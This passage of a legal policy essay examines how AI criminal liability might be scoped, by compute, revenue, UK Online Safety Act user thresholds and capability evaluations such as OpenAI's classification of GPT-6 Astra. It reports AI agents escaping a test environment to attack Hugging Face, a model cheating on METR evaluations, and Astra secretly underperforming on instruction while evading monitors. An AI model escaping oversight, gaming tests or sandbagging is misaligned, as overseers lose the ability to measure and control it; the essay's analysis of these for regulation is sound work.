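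David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised the compute threshold the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage.

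Sacks would be right about a law that used 10²⁵ FLOP alone, because a training run of that size costs about $14m at the prices assumed above, and many start-ups can raise that much. But Anthropic's framework also has the financial test, and a start-up that spends $1bn a year on AI is not a small business. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still cited the financial conditions in November when it explained the framework behind the bill. If the bill keeps them, most of the companies Sacks is worried about would be exempt.

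However, his word "eventually" deserves some weight. Anthropic would adjust the $500m threshold for inflation, but AI companies' revenues are growing much faster than prices. To address this, the framework would have a government agency review the criteria every year.

The dispute is partly about motive. Sacks had accused Anthropic a year earlier of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports. The framework's thresholds support his claim, since they would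 bind Anthropic and exempt most of its smaller rivals.

Safety advocates had a different and better complaint. The draft would override some state laws, and the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge of an imminent catastrophic risk. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Nathan Calvin thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does.

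Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the bill. Cimino promised clearer limits on overriding state law and further work on incident reporting. The four main criticisms he answered did not include the compute threshold.

### Regulating the company or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that the law should usually apply to the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, and that a company's spending on AI research and development could decide which businesses those are. (Ramakrishnan later called Anthropic's draft bill "astonishingly bad".)

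Much of the danger comes from how a company works. Weak security lets thieves steal any of its models, and careless managers may give an unfinished model access to the internet. A company can also combine several models into one system, or run thousands of copies of a model, without any single training run crossing a threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this argument, since it arose from the way OpenAI set up an internal test. A regulator that waited until a finished model was released would have acted too late.

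A spending test also has practical advantages. Compute thresholds become outdated quickly and miss improvements made after training. A company that wants to stay at the frontier, however, will probably have to keep spending heavily. A spending test also exempts small firms that build on large models.

But a dangerous model does not become safer when a small company owns it. Better methods let later developers, perhaps dozens of them, match an old frontier model for far less money. A court also can't judge a stolen, bought or downloaded model by how much its owner spends. If a large lab sold a dangerous model to a firm of eight people, a law based only on spending would no longer cover the model's owner.

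This is less of a problem for the kind of regulation Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. A regulator has limited staff and can sensibly begin with the few companies doing most of the frontier work. A criminal court hears one case at a time, after the harm has occurred, so it doesn't need to prioritise companies in the same way.

The existing laws combine the two approaches, using compute to identify the model and revenue or spending to identify the company. Their weakness is that a developer has no substantial duty unless it meets both tests. Anthropic's framework also requires both, although a developer can meet the company test through spending instead of revenue.

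### Revenue as a limit on criminal liability

A revenue threshold is reasonable for reporting duties, because writing a framework, hiring auditors and filing quarterly summaries take staff time whether or not a company has customers. If a lab with no sales files nothing, officials lose some information, but they still receive reports from the companies whose models most people use. They can also collect the missing reports once the lab starts selling.

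Nobody can make up for a missing safety test after the model has caused a disaster. The months before a lab's first sale may also be its most dangerous, because it has a new model, few staff and a strong incentive to finish quickly. A criminal offence with a $500m revenue threshold would not cover the lab during that time. The lab could even stay exempt for years by using its model privately, perhaps to design the next one, since only sales produce revenue.

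A developer's revenue can also come from business unrelated to AI. California counts gross revenue from every source, so a car maker that trained the pre-revenue lab's model would be a large frontier developer because of its car sales. Anthropic would count only revenue derived from AI, which is more relevant but harder to measure. For example, a search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could dispute how much of its revenue derives from AI.

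A developer that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP can also pay for safety tests. The usual reason for exempting companies with little revenue, that they can't afford to comply, is therefore weak at that scale. A court applying a graded defence could make allowances for the few developers that got their computing for free.

Investors might still be reluctant to fund a young lab that could be prosecuted. They would have less reason to worry if the law clearly explained what such a lab should do, and a published list of basic tests and controls would help more than an exemption that ended as soon as the business succeeded. Some investors would probably withdraw anyway, but the offence would be working as intended if they withdrew because the lab could not show that its model was under control.

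The FRONTIER Act uses revenue to decide which developers owe audits and reports, but its emergency orders, and the crime of violating one, apply regardless of revenue. An AI failure-to-prevent offence should follow the same pattern and cover every developer above the compute threshold. The higher tiers could then affect the evidence a court expects. A court might ask a large lab for its verifier's reports, but accept a shorter record of equally rigorous tests from a pre-revenue lab.

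If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a state could probably still create a failure-to-prevent offence. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and punishing a developer for harm doesn't fall into any of these categories. But if a state made an outside audit a condition of the defence, federal law might override that part of its statute. It would be safer to let the jury treat an audit as evidence of reasonable precautions without requiring one.

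## The UK Online Safety Act, which sets duties by number of users and by risk

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 determines which safety measures a company must take by how many people use its service and how risky the service is, rather than by compute or revenue. The Act covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, meaning websites and apps where people can come across content from other users. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it mainly through investigations and fines. The Act shows how a law can scale duties by deployment reach, and what goes wrong when a small service is very dangerous.

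### Basic duties and extra duties

Every regulated user-to-user service must assess the risk that people will find illegal content on it, reduce that risk, let users report such content and handle their complaints. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess and reduce the risks to them. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told MPs in February 2025 that she expected the Act to cover more than 100,000 services, according to Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B)* (2025).

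A few dozen services have extra duties because of their user numbers and functions. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, first published in July 2026, lists them in three categories.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Functions | Services listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 34m, or over 7m | Over 34m: a content recommender system. Over 7m: a recommender system and a way to forward or share content | 11, including Facebook, TikTok and X |
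| 2A | Over 7m | A search engine not confined to one topic | 4 |
| 2B | Over 3m | Direct messages between users | 24, including Discord and Pornhub |

A content recommender system is an algorithm that affects which users' posts other users see. Ofcom chose the figure of 34m, half the population, because it reasoned that on a service with that many users such a system can spread a post widely on its own. On a service used by a tenth of the population, or 7m people, users probably have to pass the post on as well. The exact figures were a matter of judgement. Ofcom estimated that 12 to 16 services would qualify and thought that number about right, so there is no reason to expect 7m to be meaningful for AI.

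Category 1 services have the most extra duties, but few of these duties concern the worst harms. In July 2026 Ofcom proposed that these services should offer adults optional identity checks, let them filter out unverified accounts, and give news publishers a chance to respond before removing their content. Such rules make sense for companies with a large influence on public debate, but a forum that encourages suicide may cause deaths even if it has very little such influence.

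### How Ofcom combines size with risk

Ofcom's codes of practice for illegal content address danger more directly. Its *Statement at a glance* divides services by size, with "large" meaning more than 7m monthly UK users, and by the provider's own risk assessment. When Ofcom issued the codes in December 2024, providers had to consider 17 kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, fraud and grooming. Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026) reports that cyberflashing has since become the eighteenth.

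The following totals count only the measures that apply to every user-to-user service in a group.

| | Low risk of every harm | Medium or high risk of one harm | Medium or high risk of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller service | 14 | 16 | 26 |
| Large service | 27 | 27 | 28 |

A small service with several risks has nearly twice as many measures as a small low-risk one. The extra measures include staff training, content policies and enough moderators. For large services, risk makes almost no difference to the number of measures. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* defends this because large providers have greater resources and reach, but it also states that some services are inherently risky "even when their reach is small".

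Other measures depend on particular risks, and Ofcom relaxes the size requirement for some of the gravest harms. A large service must check uploads against known images of child sexual abuse if it has a medium or high risk of hosting them. A smaller service must do so if its risk is high and it has more than 700,000 UK users. A high-risk file-sharing service must do so regardless of its number of users.

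The grid counts kinds of harm without weighing them, a weakness that would matter for AI. A small service with a high risk of terrorist content and no other significant risk belongs in the middle column. A small service with medium risks of fraud and drug dealing belongs in the right-hand column, where ten more of the general measures apply. An AI model might be dangerous in only one way, such as helping someone design a virus, so an AI grid should be based on the worst plausible harm.

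Providers also assess their own risk, which gives them a reason to choose a low level. In the first year Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments, asked 11 providers to revisit theirs and asked five to reconsider their risk levels, according to Mondaq's *New Year New Risk Assessment*. These reviews are fairly reassuring, but they covered providers under Ofcom's direct supervision, and Ofcom may never read an obscure site's assessment. Ofcom expects providers to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive, and an AI offence should adopt the same rule.

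The codes are a safe harbour, so Ofcom must treat a provider that carries out every applicable measure as complying with the duties the codes cover. The Bribery Act never gave small firms this kind of certainty. Several charities objected that a provider could find a serious risk in its own assessment, do nothing about it because no measure in the codes covered it, and still comply. A code for AI developers should protect those who follow it, except where they knew of a danger it did not address.

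### The dispute over small, dangerous services

Before the Act passed, Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* warned that a dangerous service might stay small to escape the heavier duties. Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, proposed letting ministers define Category 1 by a service's functions alone. The government resisted at first but later conceded. In September 2023 a minister assured MPs that the thresholds could depend on user numbers, functions or both.

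Ofcom nevertheless recommended a minimum number of users in both Category 1 tests. The technology secretary at the time was unhappy that the rules would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and that they left out "small but risky services". Her officials replied that Category 1 was for services that influence public debate, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and children. After the 2024 election her successor raised the issue of suicide forums, but he too accepted Ofcom's figures.

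Clark conceded to MPs that the regulations were unlikely to cover small but risky services. Her critics accused the government of ignoring a change that Parliament had fought for. One critic wanted Category 1 to include every service with livestreaming, because abusers persuade children to broadcast themselves and nobody can check the video before it is shown. On 24 February 2025 the Lords voted by 86 to 55 to regret the omission and ask the government to withdraw the regulations, as UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B)* (2025) records. The vote did not block the regulations, which took effect three days later.

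The government's main reply was that the duties on illegal content and child safety apply to services of every size. It also pointed to an Ofcom taskforce on small, risky services. By September 2026, two sites showing graphic violence had introduced age checks after the taskforce contacted them, and seven other sites had blocked UK visitors, according to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*. This modest progress did not require putting any of the sites in Category 1. Fines have worked less well. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom had imposed £7m in penalties by October 2026 and that most of it was still unpaid.

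The reply is reasonable for online safety because a service below the thresholds still has basic duties, whereas a developer below the scope threshold of an AI offence would have none. Blocking British users would also achieve less with AI. Blocking them from a violent website keeps British children away from it, but blocking them from an AI model does not protect a British hospital from someone abroad who uses the model to attack its computers.

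### Wikipedia's challenge

Setting duties by number of users can also cover services that are not dangerous. About 26m people in the UK read Wikipedia each month, and volunteers write and moderate it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 because of minor features such as the New Pages Feed, an algorithmic list that helps moderators check new articles. Readers could then have chosen to filter out unverified editors' work, which is hard to arrange when a single sentence may have had 11 authors. Wikipedia could have avoided Category 1 by turning away about three-quarters of its UK readers.

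The foundation and a volunteer editor took the government to court in 2025, arguing that ministers had failed to consider how differently these features work on different sites, and that the thresholds were irrational and violated human rights. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025), the High Court dismissed the claim. The human rights arguments failed largely because neither side had asked the court to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. Mr Justice Johnson saw no reason to treat charities differently, since a site can influence public debate whether or not it makes a profit. But he warned that his decision was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

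Ofcom decided in July 2026 that Wikipedia was not in Category 1. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, writes in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* that the decision rested on a "novel reading of the law". The foundation still wants a permanent exemption because Ofcom put Wikipedia on a list of services with at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1. Services on this list have no extra duties, but Ofcom may reclassify them later.

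Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that Ofcom had expected to announce its categories in the summer of 2025 but that the case delayed them, which affected other companies too. Several companies have since appealed against their classification. The extra duties will not begin until 2027, more than three years after the Act became law, and an AI product can gain or lose most of its users in that time.

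The judge accepted that fixed numerical thresholds normally suit systems such as welfare benefits, where officials make huge numbers of decisions. He observed that fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1, so Parliament could have let Ofcom decide each case individually, although it had chosen not to. For an AI offence, a regulator could also assess developers individually, because few train the most powerful models. It would have to tell each developer the result in advance.

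### How far the Act reaches chatbots

Ofcom placed ChatGPT Search in Category 2A because it is a search engine with enough users. It added that this did not mean the extra duties cover all of ChatGPT, including answers that are not search content. It took the same position on Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook.

Under the 2023 Act, a chatbot that neither searches nor shows one user's content to another is not a search or user-to-user service. Someone could therefore get the same dangerous instructions from two functions of one product when the Act covers only one of them. An AI offence should apply to the developer's system as a whole.

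### What user numbers measure

The number of users is a good measure of frequent, moderate harms. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously bad medical advice in one conversation out of a million. With 20m users who each have ten conversations a month, this would happen 200 times a month. With 20,000 users, it would happen once every five months. The larger provider should spend much more on finding and correcting such errors, even though the two chatbots are equally reliable.

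The number of users doesn't show how much each of them uses the service. The Wikimedia Foundation complained that people spent about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia and 32 hours on Meta's sites. Officials thought time spent with recommender systems would be too hard to measure. AI use should be easier to measure, since developers that run their own models already meter it to charge for it. A law could count conversations or tokens instead of people. It would also need to treat business customers separately, as the EU's criteria do, because one hospital may use a model to treat thousands of patients.

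User numbers are a much weaker guide to the risk of a catastrophe, because a model with 500 users could be the most dangerous one available. More users mean more chances that one of them is malicious, but people planning an attack will look for a model that helps them, and may prefer an obscure one with weak safeguards to a popular one that refuses.

A model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users, so a user threshold would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. For internal systems, the number of agents running at once and what they can connect to would be more informative than the number of users.

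Nobody knows how many people use a model once its weights are published. Even Wikipedia can only estimate its user numbers, because readers need not log in, some use several devices or hide their location, and some apparent readers are bots. But Wikipedia can measure the traffic to its own servers. The open-weight lab can count only the downloads from its own page, and one download might supply a million people while another might never be used. A prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that such a model had more than 7m users. The lab's liability would also depend on how popular other people made the model after release.

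### A grid of reach and severity

Reach should therefore affect what the graded defence requires, but not who the offence covers. In the grid below, "catastrophic" means roughly what it does in California's SB 53. "Serious" covers lesser disasters, such as disabling one hospital's computers. Each developer would have to take the precautions for the worst harm its system could plausibly cause and for any milder harms it could cause.

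| Worst plausible harm | Internal use only | Limited number of users | Mass use or published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Short written risk assessment | Basic tests; a way to report faults | Wider tests; regular checks of answers, where the developer runs the model |
| Serious | Tests for the dangerous ability; sealed test environments; logs | The same, plus customer checks and monitoring for misuse | The same where possible, plus outside testing before release |
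| Catastrophic | Outside testing; strong security; constant supervision of agents; power to shut them down | The same, plus strict limits on who has access | The same, plus gradual release; weights normally stay private |

Ofcom recommends nearly the same number of measures for all large services, whatever their risk, while this grid sets nearly the same precautions for any model that could cause a catastrophe, however widely it is used.

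If the large lab's chatbot has 20m UK users and its model could help someone shut down a power grid, the lab belongs in the bottom right-hand cell and needs everything listed there. It also needs the checks for moderate harms, since bad advice will probably injure more of its users in an ordinary year than any attack will.

The pre-revenue lab has trained a similarly dangerous model, but only its 40 staff and several hundred agents use it. The lab belongs at the bottom left. It doesn't need customer checks or a complaints desk, but it needs outside testing, security and supervision as rigorous as the large lab's. A threshold of 7m users would exempt it completely.

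Suppose tests show that the open-weight lab's model could help disable a hospital's computers but nothing worse. The model belongs on the right of the middle row, and nobody has to estimate how many users it has. Because the lab cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, it has to take nearly all its precautions before release. If the model could only give bad advice, the top row would apply and wider tests would be enough, however many people downloaded it.

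Because a jury would decide all this after a disaster, the statute should assign a developer to a row based on what it knew, or would have learned from reasonable tests, when it released the model or began using it internally. A developer that ran no tests should not get a lower row because it was ignorant of the danger.

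## Capability evaluations as the trigger for a criminal duty

A legislature might want an AI offence to apply only once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The largest laboratories already use such tests. Their published voluntary frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. In 2026 OpenAI decided for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its highest threshold. The decision took several weeks and considerable judgement, so it is hard to say on which day a criminal duty would have begun.

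### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

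- with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them;
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what followed.

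| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical ability | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient | Announced limits on access to its advanced cyber abilities |
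| 3 September | Unchanged | Began releasing Astra |

Part of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component and tests how far it can turn them into attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on these, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

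Stronger evidence came from experts who had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They could supervise it but not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

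The security company Irregular also tested Astra, with more mixed results. Astra completed 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main set, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A lawyer could dispute the classification based on the framework's wording. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI and Irregular seem to have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI was probably right to classify Astra as Critical anyway, because a company choosing its own precautions should err on the side of caution. But a criminal court has to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

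Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree with the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The framework calls the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold a "holistic judgment", informed but not determined by test scores.

OpenAI put substantial safeguards on Astra. It trained the model to refuse more requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other programs monitor for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and can stop it. The company also encrypted its saved copies of Astra and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

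The framework had not specified these safeguards in advance. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in August the company was still rewriting it, and most of the text dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required while deciding whether it had one. A legislature that creates a crime must define the required conduct before a suspect model exists, even though a company can leave this until later under its own policy.

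### When the duty would have begun

Suppose an AI offence had covered any model with Critical cyber ability, and Astra had escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's computers on 20 August. OpenAI's liability would depend on whether the statute referred to actual, known or reasonably discoverable ability.

If the duty depends on the model's actual ability, it began at some unknown point during training, before anyone had tested for that ability. A prosecutor might be able to prove the ability afterwards, using the attack as evidence, but OpenAI could not have known when its duty started.

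If only known ability counts, the duty arguably began on 1 September. The offence would then not cover the attack on 20 August, although OpenAI had warned the public about the model 13 days earlier. The large training run that restarted on 28 August would also predate the duty. A developer could also delay the duty by putting off its own decision.

If the duty depends on capability that the developer could reasonably have discovered, it began when proper tests would have revealed the danger. That might have been around 6 August, when OpenAI decided it could not rule out Critical capability, or earlier if it should have tested sooner. This rule, already suggested for the grid of reach and severity, is the best of the three because it also does not blame a developer for a danger that no reasonable test would have found.

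A criminal duty triggered by OpenAI's Critical rating would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it was not involved, so the agents that were involved must have been running on lower-rated models. They did the damage because they were weakly supervised and had a way out of the test environment. A duty that applies only at the highest capability level therefore starts too late.

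### What people must be able to know in advance

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting anyone for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that it also requires offences to be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what could make them liable.

English common law has the same principle. In R v Rimmington and Goldstein (2005), Lord Bingham held in the House of Lords that no one should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know what it forbids before they act. The case concerned public nuisance, which was then an offence defined only by past cases. Anthony Rimmington had posted 538 packages of racist material to individuals. Harry Goldstein had posted salt to a friend as a joke, and some leaked out at a sorting office, where staff feared it was anthrax.

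The Lords decided that public nuisance, properly defined, was clear enough, but that neither man had committed it. Rimmington's letters had affected separate individuals, not the public as a group. The prosecution had not shown that Goldstein knew, or ought to have known, that the salt would escape. In Goldstein's case, the Lords accepted that a person could be guilty of public nuisance if he had the means of knowing what would happen and should have used them. This ruling is useful for an AI offence because it means English criminal law has already based liability on what a defendant could have found out.

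American courts rely on the constitutional right to due process. A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Colautti v Franklin (1979) is the closest precedent to the Astra problem. A Pennsylvania law imposed duties on doctors performing abortions if a fetus was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it "may be viable". The Supreme Court struck this provision down. Doctors could not tell whether "may be viable" meant something different from "viable", or whether their own honest judgement would protect them, and experts could disagree about a particular case. (The Court has since overruled Roe v Wade, but its objection to the vague wording did not depend on a right to abortion.)

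"Critical" and "cannot rule out Critical" differ in much the same way. A statute would have to choose one and say whether the developer's view need only be honest or must also be reasonable.

Many criminal offences use broad words such as "reasonable", and courts usually uphold them. In R v Misra and Srivastava (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter after failing to recognise a patient's infection argued that nobody could predict when a jury would consider negligence "gross". The Court of Appeal held that the offence was certain enough for Article 7. In Cantoni v France (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacies could sell. He argued that the legal definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court ruled against him, partly because people in business can be expected to take special care over the risks their work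 involves. The same reasoning would very probably apply to a company that trains frontier models.

The US Supreme Court explained the limits of this tolerance in Johnson v United States (2015). It struck down part of a sentencing law that required judges to decide whether a type of crime, in its ordinary form, carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. To do so, judges had to imagine an ordinary burglary or an ordinary attempt to flee the police. The Court saw no general problem with asking a jury whether what a defendant actually did was risky.

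"Reasonable precautions" is on the safe side of that line, because the jury would examine what the developer actually did. A statutory capability threshold is closer to the wrong side, because it depends on what a model could do. Unless the law specifies the tools, the time and the number of attempts, applying the threshold depends on an imaginary test.

### How reliable the tests are

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In 2026, it gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust. A statutory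 duty that began at 40 hours would have applied under the second and third methods but not the first.

It is not obvious whether a court should count cheating on an evaluation as failure. Doing so is fair if the aim is to measure useful work. If the law is concerned with danger, a model that succeeds by breaking the rules is hardly less worrying than one that follows them, though exploiting a flaw in a test does not prove that the model could do 270 hours of work without cheating.

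The second example is Astra itself. ARC Prize, which runs a test based on unfamiliar puzzle games, gave it two scores on the day of its release, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the standard setup ARC Prize uses to compare developers, and the higher from a setup with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The standard setup is better for ranking models, but the other is more relevant to danger because an attacker will use the best software available.

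These tests do not measure dangerous abilities directly, but tests that do can have the same problem. OpenAI used 80% as a warning level on a set of questions about the practical difficulties of making biological weapons. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% when they counted as right. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model. That caution is sensible, but counting refusals as right answers would be an odd way to prove an element of a crime.

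A model that recognises a test might also hide its abilities or behave unusually well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it, and the company concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that did this without being told to.

A working attack therefore gives a prosecutor good evidence that a model had an ability, while a poor test score gives a developer only weak evidence that it did not. If Astra breaks into a browser, experts can repeat the attack in court, and the test scores hardly matter. If a model fails a test, it may only have needed more time, better tools or a differently worded request. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

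Under Daubert v Merrell Dow (1993), American federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence consider, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate and whether standards control its use. Capability tests do badly on error rates because nobody has an independent measure of what a model can do. Their results are much better evidence of what a developer knew than of what its model can do. OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated, but a company that had seen it could not claim that it had no warning.

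### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Making it a crime for a developer to ignore its own threshold would spare the legislature from defining dangerous capability, but it would let each developer decide what the offence covers. A developer with a strict policy would have more duties than one with a lax policy, and a developer with no policy would have none.

Developers also change their policies. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in April 2026 to add a new kind of capability level. Some of these changes may be improvements, since developers are still learning. But if the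 thresholds in these policies had been part of the criminal law, each change would have altered the definition of a crime without a legislative vote.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. This is understandable in a market, but a criminal duty should not weaken because a competitor is careless. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version better than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

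The frameworks are still useful at trial. If a developer departed from its published policy before an accident, a jury could fairly expect it to explain why.

### The incentive not to test

A duty that begins only when a developer learns of a danger gives the developer a reason not to look for one. Suppose testing would cost the pre-revenue lab $2m, and the lab sees a one-in-four chance that the tests would reveal a dangerous ability requiring $80m of safeguards. The expected cost of testing is $22m. If the lab does not test, it pays nothing unless something goes wrong, and even then it could say that it did not know of the danger.

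OpenAI tested Astra and published an unwelcome result, which suggests that reputation and the wish to avoid a disaster already give developers some reason to test and publish. But no one could prosecute OpenAI for what it found. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of a pause in training and testing that September as a reason for common standards across the industry. A laboratory that faced this disadvantage and also expected prosecutors to use its test reports as evidence might run fewer tests, choose easier ones or write less down.

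If the duty depends on capabilities a developer could reasonably have discovered, the developer loses much of the advantage of not testing, because a court would judge an untested model by what proper tests would have shown. The prosecutor would still have to prove this after the event, perhaps without a copy of the model as it was at the time.

### Making the duty more certain

A public agency could examine a model, designate it as dangerous and tell the developer when the duty begins. Under a comparable procedure in American drug law, the government can temporarily ban a new drug after publishing 30 days' notice. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in Touby v United States (1991), even though it allows an official's order to make manufacturing the drug a crime.

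Designation would give developers the clearest warning, but it may be too slow. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first announcing it, so a 30-day notice given on 7 August would have expired after the release began. An agency would need the power to issue an interim order as soon as a developer reported that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, with a full hearing afterwards. It would also need enough staff. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but had limited time and could not complete some of its tests.

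An AI statute could specify the test, the tools, the number of attempts and the score, much as drink-driving law sets a limit for alcohol in the breath and approves the devices that measure it, so that nobody has to argue about what "drunk" means. But a fixed capability test would soon become too easy for new models, a problem breath tests don't have. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, and OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because models had become too good at them. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a test they knew in advance.

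On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word-parts that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better model would score lower. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity may help companies coordinate, but it would be a worse element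 of a crime than training compute, which a prosecutor can at least check against invoices.

A statute could make it a separate offence to train or use a powerful model without testing it, even if the model never does any harm. Drink-driving law already takes this approach. A driver who refuses to give a breath sample for analysis, without a reasonable excuse, commits a separate offence with penalties close to those for drink-driving, so refusing gains the driver little. The penalty for not testing a model would likewise have to be heavy enough that developers did not gain by skipping the tests.

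This duty can begin when the developer takes a step it always knows it is taking, such as starting a training run or giving a model to its staff, whereas it may not know when the model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

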